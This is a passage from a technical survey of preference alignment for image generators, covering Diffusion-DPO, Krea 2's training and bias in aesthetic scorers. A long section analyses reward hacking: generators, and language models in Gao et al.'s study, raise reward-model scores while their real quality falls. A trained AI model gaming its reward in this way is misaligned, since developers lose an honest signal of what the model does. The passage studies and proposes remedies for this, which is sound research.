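The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant shared by both rewards cancels. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the generator then contains an implicit reward model, in which a picture's reward is high if the generator is more likely than the base model to produce it. A developer can train the generator directly by fitting this reward to human choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

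For diffusion models, the probabilities are again out of reach. Diffusion-DPO replaces them with denoising errors. The program adds static to the chosen picture $x^w$ and the rejected picture $x^l$, and measures how much larger the generator's error is than the base model's:

$$d = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2$$

With constant factors absorbed into $\beta$, the loss is

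$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(-\beta\,(d^w - d^l)\big)\big]$$

Training on a pair takes four network runs, one by each of the two models on each of the two pictures, and no image generation, but it requires many pairs. *ToPO* (2026) describes the usual dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, which has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts after ties are removed. The pictures come from older generators, so the choices may contain little information about the mistakes of the generator being trained. In *Flow-GRPO*'s tests, preference optimization worked better on fresh pairs from the current generator, but making those pairs required a reward model again.

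Learning from both the preferred and the rejected picture appears to help. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) gives average ImageReward scores for Pick-a-Pic prompts: 0.51 for Stable Diffusion XL, 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.76 after Diffusion-DPO. Yuan and colleagues' self-play method uses a similar loss but needs no human choices between pictures.

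The loss depends only on the gap between the two errors, which is a weakness. Suppose a rater preferred A to D. Training might lower the error on A by 0.01 and raise the error on D by 0.03, or it might raise the error on A by 0.01 and on D by 0.05. The gap widens by 0.04 both times, so the loss is the same, but in the second case the generator has become worse at producing A.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and found that the errors on chosen and rejected pictures both tended to rise. The generator's pictures could get worse even while the gap between the two errors kept growing in the intended direction. Their remedy weakens the push away from the rejected picture whenever that push would also raise the error on the chosen one.

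### Krea 2, a production case

Commercial developers combine several of these methods. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes how the company Krea trained Krea 2, its 2026 generator. After ordinary training, Krea fine-tuned the model on a small, hand-picked set of beautiful images, then applied preference optimization and finally reinforcement learning.

Preference optimization had two stages. The team started with a large number of synthetic pairs, most of which included at least one picture generated by the model being trained. It then calibrated the result using only human annotations, made by people inside the company who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks. Such annotators can target the current model's mistakes, which is impossible with comparisons between older generators' pictures. But there are bound to be few of these annotators, and their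 taste may not match the customers'.

The Krea team ran into the same problem as Fu and colleagues. With several mixtures of preference data, the model became less likely to produce the preferred picture as well as the rejected one, though the probability of the rejected one fell faster. That would be fine if both pictures were worse than what the model could already produce, but often they were not. The model also drifted from what it had learned in ordinary training, and late in the process its pictures showed fine-grained artefacts. The team's variant of DPO, STPO, adds another loss term to reduce this drift.

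The reinforcement learning stage used a GRPO-style method with four rewards:

- a general aesthetic score, which drives most of the training
- a rubric for each prompt, which checks whether the picture follows it
- a score for text rendering
- a score for artefacts and structure

The team added the last one because a model trained only for beauty and prompt-following learned to make pictures that looked good at first glance but had extra fingers or malformed limbs. General vision-language judges often missed these errors.

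For the aesthetic score, the team tried both a Bradley–Terry model that scores one picture at a time and a vision-language model that compares two. The vision-language model could make better use of a language model's reasoning, but the Bradley–Terry model was simpler and faster and had no position bias. The team chose the Bradley–Terry model because training requires scores for a very large number of pictures. The team also dropped or gave less weight to prompts that were too easy or too hard, or that produced pictures with nearly equal rewards, because they provide little signal for the group-relative calculation.

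Krea trained a second model, the prompt expander, to rewrite short prompts as detailed descriptions for the generator. The expander is rewarded for the quality of the resulting pictures and for faithfulness to the original request. With only these rewards, it could learn to turn every request for a country road into a description of a blazing sunset, so the team added a reward for variety. DINOv3, an image network, converts each picture in a group into a list of numbers, and the reward is higher when the lists differ more. When the team tried phasing this reward out during training, the pictures quickly became less varied, so they kept it throughout.

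Lee and colleagues at Krea report that their model ranks in the top ten on the text-to-image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. That ranking reflects every stage of training, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of human preferences. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports a more direct comparison based on blind votes on Arena, where training with DiffusionNFT raised the scores of two other generators, FLUX.2-dev from 1,133 to 1,202 and Ideogram-4 from 1,204 to 1,224. On the Elo scale, these gains correspond to win rates of about 60% and 53% against the same models without that training. The smaller gain is not far above the margin of error.

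## Reward hacking: higher scores, worse pictures

As a generator trains on a reward model, its scores can keep rising while its pictures get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. The term covers any training that raises the reward without improving what the developers wanted it to measure, or while making that worse. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a stricter definition. They call a reward $\tilde R$ hackable if some generator that earns the highest possible average $\tilde R$ does worse than the base model on the true reward $R$:

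$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best for } \tilde R}[R] < \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[R]$$

Their example is a generator trained only on text accuracy. When prompted for a storefront with "GARDO" written on it, it produces noisy, unrealistic pictures with blurred backgrounds. This is easy to explain because the text score measures only the letters. Hacking of a preference model is harder to explain, because such a model is supposed to predict how much people like the whole picture. It can happen in two main ways.

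### High scores select for errors

A picture can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the highest scores tend to go to pictures for which both are true. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the consequence. Suppose a picture's score $S$ is its true quality $X$ plus an error $Z$, where both follow bell curves, the error doesn't depend on the quality, and the average error is zero. The expected quality of a picture with score $s$ is then

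$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, so half of any gain in score is error. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and a developer generates 16 pictures of a country road, the highest-scoring picture will, on average, score about 2.5 above the mean but be only about 1.25 better. The highest-scoring of 1,000 pictures would score about 4.6 above the mean and be about 2.3 better.

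Stricter selection still produces better pictures, but the improvement is smaller than the scores suggest. A more accurate reward model narrows the gap. If the variance of the error were a quarter of the variance of the quality, four-fifths of the gain in score would be real. Under these assumptions, quality never falls as the score rises, so something else must cause the decline researchers observe.

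### Training reaches pictures that nobody rated

Suppose people judge pictures of a road only by how vivid they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their liking for a picture of vividness $v$ is $12v - v^2$. Liking rises until vividness reaches 6, then falls. The rated pictures all have a vividness between 1 and 5, where liking rises from 11 to 35. A reward model that fits a straight line to five pictures, one at each whole number in that range, predicts that each extra point of vividness adds 6 to liking.

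The line summarizes the ratings fairly well. But training pushes the generator towards a vividness of 10, where the line predicts a liking of 67. The actual liking is 20, the same as for a dull picture with a vividness of 2. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but they also have to extrapolate when scoring unfamiliar pictures.

Gao and colleagues measured the resulting rise and fall in language models. Human comparisons are expensive, so a large reward model took the place of the people. Smaller reward models learned from about 100,000 of its choices, and a language model then trained on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score for the answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept going up. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

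$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

This curve peaks where $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall, which $\beta$ governs, mostly to answers outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the language model could train for longer before it got worse. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance.

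Image researchers have seen a curve similar to the one found for text with a large reward model in place of human raters. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and PickScore, which was not used in training, rose together at first. With longer training, PickScore stalled or fell. The generator also began to add people the prompt hadn't requested, because the reward model tended to score pictures with people higher.

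### Different rewards, different bad habits

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards and compared the behaviors it learned. The rewards included the preference model HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector.

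Training on HPS produced striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours but made the objects less accurate. With the one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the automatic scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or ORM led to plain scenes built around a central object, with less variety and realism. Training on HPS and the detector together was more stable, but the pictures still looked unrealistic and saturated.

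All four versions also made malformed things, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't discourage these errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such an artifact. They counted how often each reward gave the clean picture the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The rate was 53% for HPS, little better than chance, 68% for ImageReward and 42% for a widely used aesthetic predictor. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, presumably because it could detect a bent racket as easily as a straight one.

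The team then built a reward for this weakness, called ArtifactReward. It is the probability that a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. A program tested wordings of the question on about 200 example pictures, revised them based on the mistakes, and kept the most accurate ones. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, although that figure may be too high if the example pictures and the test pairs come from the same small collection.

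Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the small generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the pictures. The aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

On the same benchmark, however, HPS alone improved the small generator, whose realism score was 0.36 before any of this training. The seven-billion-parameter version started at 0.55. HPS lowered its score to 0.47, while HPS plus ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66. Two generators are thin evidence, but a crude reward could plausibly help a weak generator and damage a better one. The better one has fewer of the obvious faults that the reward can detect, so more of any further increase in reward comes from the reward's errors.

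According to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), too much of the fresh noise in methods like *Flow-GRPO* leaves artifacts in the finished picture that a reward model may score as fine texture.

### What five million votes could and couldn't do

Arena's researchers had far more human ratings. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, they trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about five million votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. During training, they made small random changes to each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation, and added a little noise, so that the scores would depend less on these qualities.

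Training on this reward alone barely improved FLUX.2-dev, which had a 50.7% win rate against its base model. Ideogram 4 got worse, with a win rate of only 26.6%, even though the team had added a separate reward for text rendering. As training went on, FLUX.2's pictures followed their prompts less closely, though their visual quality did not drop. The researchers attribute this to the use of a single score, which lets a gain in beauty make up for a missing object.

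They therefore added rubric rewards. The first measured faithfulness, using about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt to check whether the requested things are in the picture. The table shows, in percent, how FLUX.2 did against its base model with different rewards. Two machine judges compared the pictures, and the last column uses prompts from an outside benchmark.

| Rewards in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Gemini, outside prompts |
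|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 | 52.7 |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6 | 36.7 | 33.6 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
| The same, with a check for unrequested additions on every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| The same, with the check only on strict prompts | 64.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| The same, with vetoes for known failures | 63.5 | 56.7 | 56.3 |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

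Neither preference nor faithfulness was enough alone. Using both worked much better, but the generator then depicted things from the prompt too explicitly. One prompt described toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

The check for unrequested additions was meant to stop this, but applying it to every prompt also removed harmless background detail. Some prompts should leave room for additions, such as the researchers' example of a country road in an Impressionist style, where a woman or some flowers would be a legitimate choice. They had a language model sort the prompts by how much freedom they leave, and applied the check only to strict ones, such as a pixel-art spaceship with no background. The sunset picture (C) would then not be penalized for its poppies. On 400 prompts, people agreed with the language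 model 89.5% of the time about which ones were strict.

The researchers next examined 205 failures of the resulting generator and found two recurring problems. It added garbled text to pictures whose prompts hadn't mentioned text, and it made pictures photorealistic when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* describes the opposite drift, towards anime, so the direction probably depends on the reward model and its data.

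A machine judge now checked for both problems during training. If $z$ is a picture's preference reward relative to the average, and $v$ is 1 when the judge finds a problem and 0 otherwise, training used

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

The check caps a garbled picture's reward at 0, so a reward of 1.3 drops to 0 and one of −0.8 stays the same. A picture that passes the check gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing. The win rate was 63.5% with this cap, compared with 52.6% when the team instead added the result of the check as a further reward.

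The veto was clearly the better way to use the checks, but the checks didn't improve the generator overall. The win rate without them was 64.2%, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The checks did change what the generator was good at. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with the vetoes and 3% without. Averaging the parameters of the two models gave the best result, 66.0%.

Training the reward model on more votes also raised the win rate. With the preference, faithfulness and strict-prompt rewards in place, it was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full 5.6 million. Most of the gain came from the first tenfold increase. With all the votes, the rubric rewards added 13.5 points to the win rate, more than the 10.5 points gained by collecting 560 times as many votes.

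These win rates are probably too high. The researchers saved each model at five points in training and reported whichever version did best on the same 1,000 prompts used for the comparison. They trained each model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. The gains are smaller with GPT-5.4 as judge, and mostly smaller on the outside prompts.

The live vote on Arena avoids the problem of machine judges. The final version of FLUX.2 gained 69 points there, and the version without vetoes or averaging gained 57.5, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence that the full recipe made pictures Arena's voters prefer. But the team put only those two versions of FLUX.2 to a live vote, so the poor result for preference-only training comes only from machine judges. Those judges were instructed to put faithfulness to the prompt first, and human voters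 might have been more forgiving of a beautiful picture with something missing.

### Loss of variety

A generator can also raise its score by making the same kind of picture repeatedly. Each picture may be good, so a rater who sees two at a time might never notice the repetition. The calculation for the four roads showed that maximizing the average reward would lead to this even with a perfectly accurate reward model. A biased model makes it worse, because it may give higher scores to a style other than the one in the prompt.

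Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for this with 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- **Faces.** A face-recognition network compares portraits of people with different ages, ethnicities and features. A lower average similarity is better.
- **Style.** For each generated picture, a network finds the real painting closest to it in style. The number of different paintings found this way gives an estimate of how much of the collection the generator can reach. The final score divides this by the same estimate for a separate set of real paintings.
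- **Layout.** An object detector measures how much the positions of objects overlap between pictures made from the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The score adds up the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast.

The D²-Align paper trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, including its own, using HPSv2.1 as the reward. The others include DanceGRPO, which is closely related to *Flow-GRPO*, and SRPO, which uses the reward's gradient.

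| Model | Similarity of faces | Style coverage | Variety of layout | Variety of tone | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost three-quarters of the base model's style coverage. Most of the test prompts specify a style, feature or lighting, so low coverage often means that the generator didn't follow the prompt. When twenty people compared the pictures and chose the model that best delivered the requested variety of tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time and the base model 26.7%. Flow-GRPO's GenEval score also fell, from 0.663 to 0.517.

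D²-Align tries to correct the reward model's bias. Chen and colleagues noticed that HPSv2.1 gave a high score to a glossy, overworked picture made for a prompt that asked for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. HPSv2.1 is a version of CLIP, so it turns the prompt into a list of numbers, and they looked for a shift in those numbers that would work better than adding any single word. D²-Align learns the shift that gives the base model's own pictures the highest scores, then keeps it fixed while the generator trains. It isn't obvious why this shift should cancel the bias, so the support for the method comes from its results.

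Those good results come from a slightly uneven comparison. D²-Align trained the generator for 20 steps, while the two GRPO methods trained it for 300, and D²-Align ended with a lower reward than either. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares models only at equal reward, because hacking gets worse as training continues. Some of D²-Align's advantage may come from raising the reward less, but not all of it, since D²-Align also beat the base model on all four measures.

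### How well the remedies work

The usual remedy is to penalize the generator for moving away from the base model. Researchers disagree about whether this does more than slow training down. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), generators trained with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at similar rewards. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the penalty had the same effect on their language models as stopping training early. In *Flow-GRPO*, however, the penalty preserved image quality at an equally high reward. Some of the disagreement may arise because *Flow-GRPO* relied on an automatic quality score and *Explicit Critic Guidance* on how the pictures looked.

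He et al. apply the penalty only to suspicious pictures. For each picture, they calculate the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, then subtract the average share it beats on two other reward models. A picture of a storefront that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but an average of 25% on the other two gets 0.70. They penalize about the 10% of pictures with the highest values. After 600 steps, text accuracy was 0.92, almost as high as without any penalty (0.93) and higher than with a penalty on every picture (0.86). The pictures' HPSv3 score stayed at the base model's level, but fell from 9.70 to 8.11 without a penalty.

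This method doesn't require anyone to name the failure in advance, but it works only if the other reward models detect it. He et al. use ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor for this. In a test by Hong et al., ImageReward scored the malformed picture higher in nearly a third of the pairs, and an aesthetic predictor did so in more than half. The method might therefore miss a picture of a person with three arms.

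Training on several rewards at once has the same weakness. It helps when the rewards have different faults, as with preference and faithfulness in the Arena study, but does little about a fault they share. Another problem is that prompts differ in how high their pictures can score, as Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. Training on a plain sum of rewards keeps pushing a picture that is already about as good as its prompt allows, and exaggeration may be the only way left to raise the score. Their method gives each prompt its own targets, based on the best combinations of scores its pictures have achieved. People preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17.1% of pictures beat the baseline on all four reward models, so most of the improvements still involved a trade-off.

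Each detector catches only failures that somebody has already seen. The Arena team wrote its two checks after looking through the failures of an earlier version. Ba and colleagues use a vision-language model to spot reward models that are starting to go wrong, but it works from examples of earlier collapses. Training a generator for higher reward may therefore produce a new failure that the detectors miss.

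The objection is right about new failures, but detectors are still useful because many failures recur. Oversaturated colours, garbled text and malformed limbs appear across different generators and rewards. ArtifactReward improved realism with all five reward combinations that Hong and colleagues tried, and at both model sizes, so a detector built from a couple of hundred examples can be useful well beyond those examples. The one-sided veto also limits the harm an imperfect detector can do. Developers who rely on detectors still have to keep looking at the pictures.

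Fresh human ratings are the best protection against failures nobody predicted, because the raters see what the generator currently produces. Krea used such ratings for its generator. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting training into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on new ratings, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final true score. This gain grows with $\beta$, which is largest where unfamiliar pictures do the most damage. New ratings don't remove the loss from selecting for the reward model's errors, since each new model makes errors too.

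Fresh comparisons also do little to prevent loss of variety, because a rater who sees two pictures can't tell that the generator has made hundreds like them. Detecting this requires measuring variety across whole groups of pictures. He and colleagues multiply the advantage of each above-average picture by its distance from the most similar picture in its group, which gives good pictures more weight if they are unusual without rewarding bad ones for being unusual. When they trained on GenEval's checks, this raised their variety score from 20.0 to 25.0, above the base model's 21.8.

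## Whose taste the score represents

Even a reward model that predicts human choices perfectly has to reduce them to one score per picture, though the people who made those choices may like very different things.

### A winner that is nobody's favourite

Suppose three equally large groups of people compare the four road pictures. One group loves the avenue of poplars (A), another the snowy lane (B), and the third the rainy road (D). All three rank the sunset (C) second, because they find it pleasant but bland. Each group is evenly divided over which of the remaining two pictures is worse.

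When people choose between A and C, only the group that loves A picks A, so C wins two to one. C beats B and D by the same margin, and A, B and D tie with one another. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly, with C scoring $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) above the other three. The reward model therefore correctly gives its highest score to a picture that is nobody's favourite.

Training then exaggerates C's lead. If the base model makes the four roads equally often and the developer sets the penalty for moving away from it at $\beta = 0.2$, the ideal generator makes C $2^5 = 32$ times as often as each of the others. C makes up 91% of the pictures, and someone who loves A sees it about once in 35 tries.

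Whether this result is fair depends on how people will use the pictures. Say each person gets 10 points of pleasure from their favourite, 7 from their second choice, and 2 from each of the other two. If one picture has to hang in a waiting room, C is the better choice because every visitor gets 7 points from it. With A, a third of visitors get 10 points and the rest get 2, an average of 4.7. Choosing C also spares everyone a picture they dislike.

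That calculation needs numbers that pairwise comparisons don't record. If a second choice were worth only 4 points, every vote would stay the same, but A would give more pleasure on average than C. Fairness would then be the only argument for C.

An image generator, however, can make a different picture for each user. If everyone got their favourite, everyone would have 10 points, and no compromise would be necessary. The program usually doesn't know which group a new user belongs to, so C is the safest guess if it shows only one picture. But if it shows four at once, it could include one of each road and let the user pick. Four versions of C would earn a higher total reward but serve that user worse.

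Large reward models pool votes in this way. The Arena model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* was trained on votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026. Its input is a prompt and an image, with no information about the person who will view the image.

### Krea's case for a single taste

In 2025 Krea argued against this kind of pooling. It distinguished goals that have a right answer, such as legible text and correct anatomy, from matters of taste. Feedback from many people helps with the first kind because they all want the same thing. But if one user loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, merging their ratings produces a mixture with too little of either style to please them. The compromise Krea describes is worse than the one in the road example, where everyone at least liked C second best.

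Krea applied the argument to a generator it developed with Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team found that fewer than a million carefully chosen images worked better than larger collections of mixed quality. It also found that public preference datasets often encouraged the symmetry, soft textures and bland composition that people associate with the "AI look".

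The release post, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls the generator "opinionated" and reports that it matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. The post gives no figures, and the company has an interest in the result. The result would be surprising if right, because in the road example a generator devoted to A would lose to C two to one. Krea's taste may be widely shared, or the usual reward models may represent the pooled taste badly.

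A real drawback of Krea's approach is that the developer chooses the taste, and users who dislike it have no say. Pooling ratings doesn't remove the developer's influence either, because the developer decides whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to keep. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that 89% of the raters for HPSv3 were aged 18 to 40. HPSv3's developers also screened raters and image pairs, which removed much of the disagreement in which unconventional taste would show up.

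Giving an image generator a deliberate taste is easier to defend when users can choose among many generators with different tastes than when most people use the same one.

By 2026 Krea was placing more weight on the user's choice. Lee and colleagues at Krea write that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default styles, and they designed Krea 2 to cover a wide range. Users can supply one reference image or mix several, and set how strongly each one affects the style. The team used automatic quality scores only to remove extremely poor images from the general training data, since a filter may reject photos that are blurred on purpose. Krea's own taste still shapes the model through the small, hand-picked collection used for fine-tuning.

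### Scoring by stated criteria

Another way to avoid a single pooled taste is to tell the reward model what matters for the task. Qian and colleagues built DyCoRM for this purpose and trained it on 23,378 pairs of images, with people's verdicts on 94,572 separate criteria.

The model first takes the prompt and both pictures and writes a list of criteria. It then compares the pictures on a given criterion or overall. A companion program, DyCoPick, collects pictures from several generators and selects the best one for each criterion. Users can also supply their own criteria. Someone who wants a picture of a road for a bedroom might ask for restful colours and get B, while someone designing a travel poster might ask for an eye-catching picture and get C.

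Qian and colleagues' test results show why an overall score can't replace judgments on individual criteria. ImageReward matched people's overall verdict on 67.2% of pairs, but only 50.3% when the question concerned a single criterion. PickScore fell from 65.9% to 49.0%. GPT-5, which can read the criterion as an instruction, fell less, from 65.5% to 58.8%. People could also declare a tie, so guessing would not give 50%. The drop would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the team deliberately included pairs where a criterion reverses the overall preference.

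Stating the criteria settles which quality people should judge, but they can still disagree about, for example, which colours are restful. The test set keeps only judgments that more than 80% of annotators shared, so the model still learns a consensus, though on a narrower question.

### Watercolours for one person

Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026) used one person's ratings as the main part of the reward. It is an open reproduction of work by the designer Surya Narreddi. A language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, writes a JavaScript program that paints a flower, using a drawing library that simulates how pigment bleeds into paper.

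The article's author had four other language models write programs that painted hibiscus flowers from photographs, then looked at the paintings one at a time, kept 178, and sorted them into "love" and "okay". During training, a machine judge compares each new painting with four from this pool, two from each tier. It makes every comparison in both orders and follows a written style description that mentions translucent washes and soft edges. The new painting's win rate becomes part of its reward. HPSv3 supplies another part, and the last tenth covers basic checks, such as whether the program runs.

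The author trained three versions with different weights:

| Weight of the personal judge | Weight of HPSv3 | Training steps | Average reward, first third | Average reward, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Comparing rewards doesn't show which version is better, because each version has a different reward. The rewards do show that a model can learn from a reward based mostly on one person's taste, although the version with the most personal reward hardly improved for its first thirty steps.

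With HPSv3 alone, three-quarters of the improvement came from making fewer bad paintings, such as nearly blank canvases. With the personal judge, the good paintings also improved, and the share of the canvas covered in paint rose from 11% to 23% in one version and from 13% to 30% in the other.

All three versions lost variety, and their typical paintings began to look like repeated attempts at the same flower. The pool contained only one kind of flower, so nothing in the reward encouraged other kinds. The author found the version with the most personal reward the most varied and interesting in the end, while the one trained on HPSv3 alone mostly converged on the same colours.

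Steering the training with just 178 rated paintings is impressive, given that HPSv3 learned from more than a million pairs. A machine judge applied the ratings, and Hugging Face reports no test of whether its judgments of new paintings matched the author's. A rising reward shows that the paintings beat the pool more often in the judge's comparisons. The evidence that the author liked them more is the author's judgment, made knowing which version had produced each painting.

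### The taste behind a widely used score

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor also reflects the taste of a small number of people, but developers have used it as a general measure of beauty. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open data for training AI, released it in 2022. It scores any picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) tested the predictor on large collections of images and then traced where its training ratings came from.

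About 60% of the training images were photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language website for photography contests, with around 210 ratings each. Another 34% were pictures generated by an early version of Stable Diffusion. The ratings for these came from 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87%. The remaining 6% had ratings from 18 volunteers. A typical picture in the two smaller groups had only one rating. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and used his own taste to decide how to weight the three groups.

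The contest scores also differed in meaning from the others, because voters judged how well a photograph fitted a theme. The researchers who first collected the scores found that they were lower in contests with negative themes, such as fear, and that the photographs voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained the predictor on each photograph's average score, which hides that disagreement.

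LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion images with scores of at least 4.5, of which about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images scoring above and below 6.5. Captions that mention women were more common above the threshold than expected by chance, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The words "woman" or "women" appear in 15,706 captions in the top group, "gay" or "gays" in 102, and "transgender" in 9.

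These figures show which images the filter keeps, but not why. Captions that mention women may more often belong to professional portraits, for example, and the predictor might score similar portraits of men just as high. The comparison also leaves out people whom the captions don't describe.

For the museum test, Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 reached 6.5. The table shows some of the museum's departments.

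| Department | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 | 6,685 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 | 37,709 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 0 | 13,269 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 0 | 13,054 |
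| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 0 | 30,011 |

None of the African, Islamic or Egyptian works reached 6.5. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor gives higher scores to Western and Japanese art, but they also note that it scores flat pictures higher than objects. That second difference seems to explain much of the gap, since the table shows that European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scores lower than either. A vase photographed against a plain background probably scores low wherever it comes from. Whatever the cause, the African works are missing from the filtered images used to train a generator.

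The results for WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western art, are easier to interpret because objects play little part in them. The score was at least 6.5 for 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, but for only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score is closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. It may still predict quite well what contest photographers like, but it is a mistake to treat their taste as a standard for all pictures.

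Developers have used the predictor both to filter training images and to grade finished pictures. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images the predictor had selected, and researchers often use it to compare generators. If the same score is used for both, the grade can't show what the filter removed. A generator trained on few Cubist paintings may be unable to make one, but its average score won't drop. Researchers also still train on the score. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (November 2026) uses it to reward rewritten prompts that lead to better-looking pictures. It is unclear how far today's commercial generators depend on the score, because developers now disclose little about their training data.

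### Race and gender in reward models

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models push pictures of people in particular directions. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the finished picture's score.

In one experiment, the prompts specified a person's race and gender, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Raising the PickScore reward increased the share of pictures that an automatic classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

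In another experiment, the prompts named only an occupation, such as a doctor. The team found starting noise that produced, for instance, an Asian woman, then changed the noise to raise the reward. With HPS as the reward, 89.2% of the people a classifier had first labelled non-White ended up labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People first labelled White nearly always kept that label. When the team lowered the reward instead, most people first labelled non-White were still labelled non-White, so the drift isn't simply a side effect of changing the noise.

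This is strong evidence of the direction in which these rewards push a generator, but not of how far it would move in ordinary training, which changes the network's parameters and often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The labels also came from a CLIP network, and HPS is a version of CLIP, so some of the measured shift could be in features that CLIP detects but a viewer would not notice.

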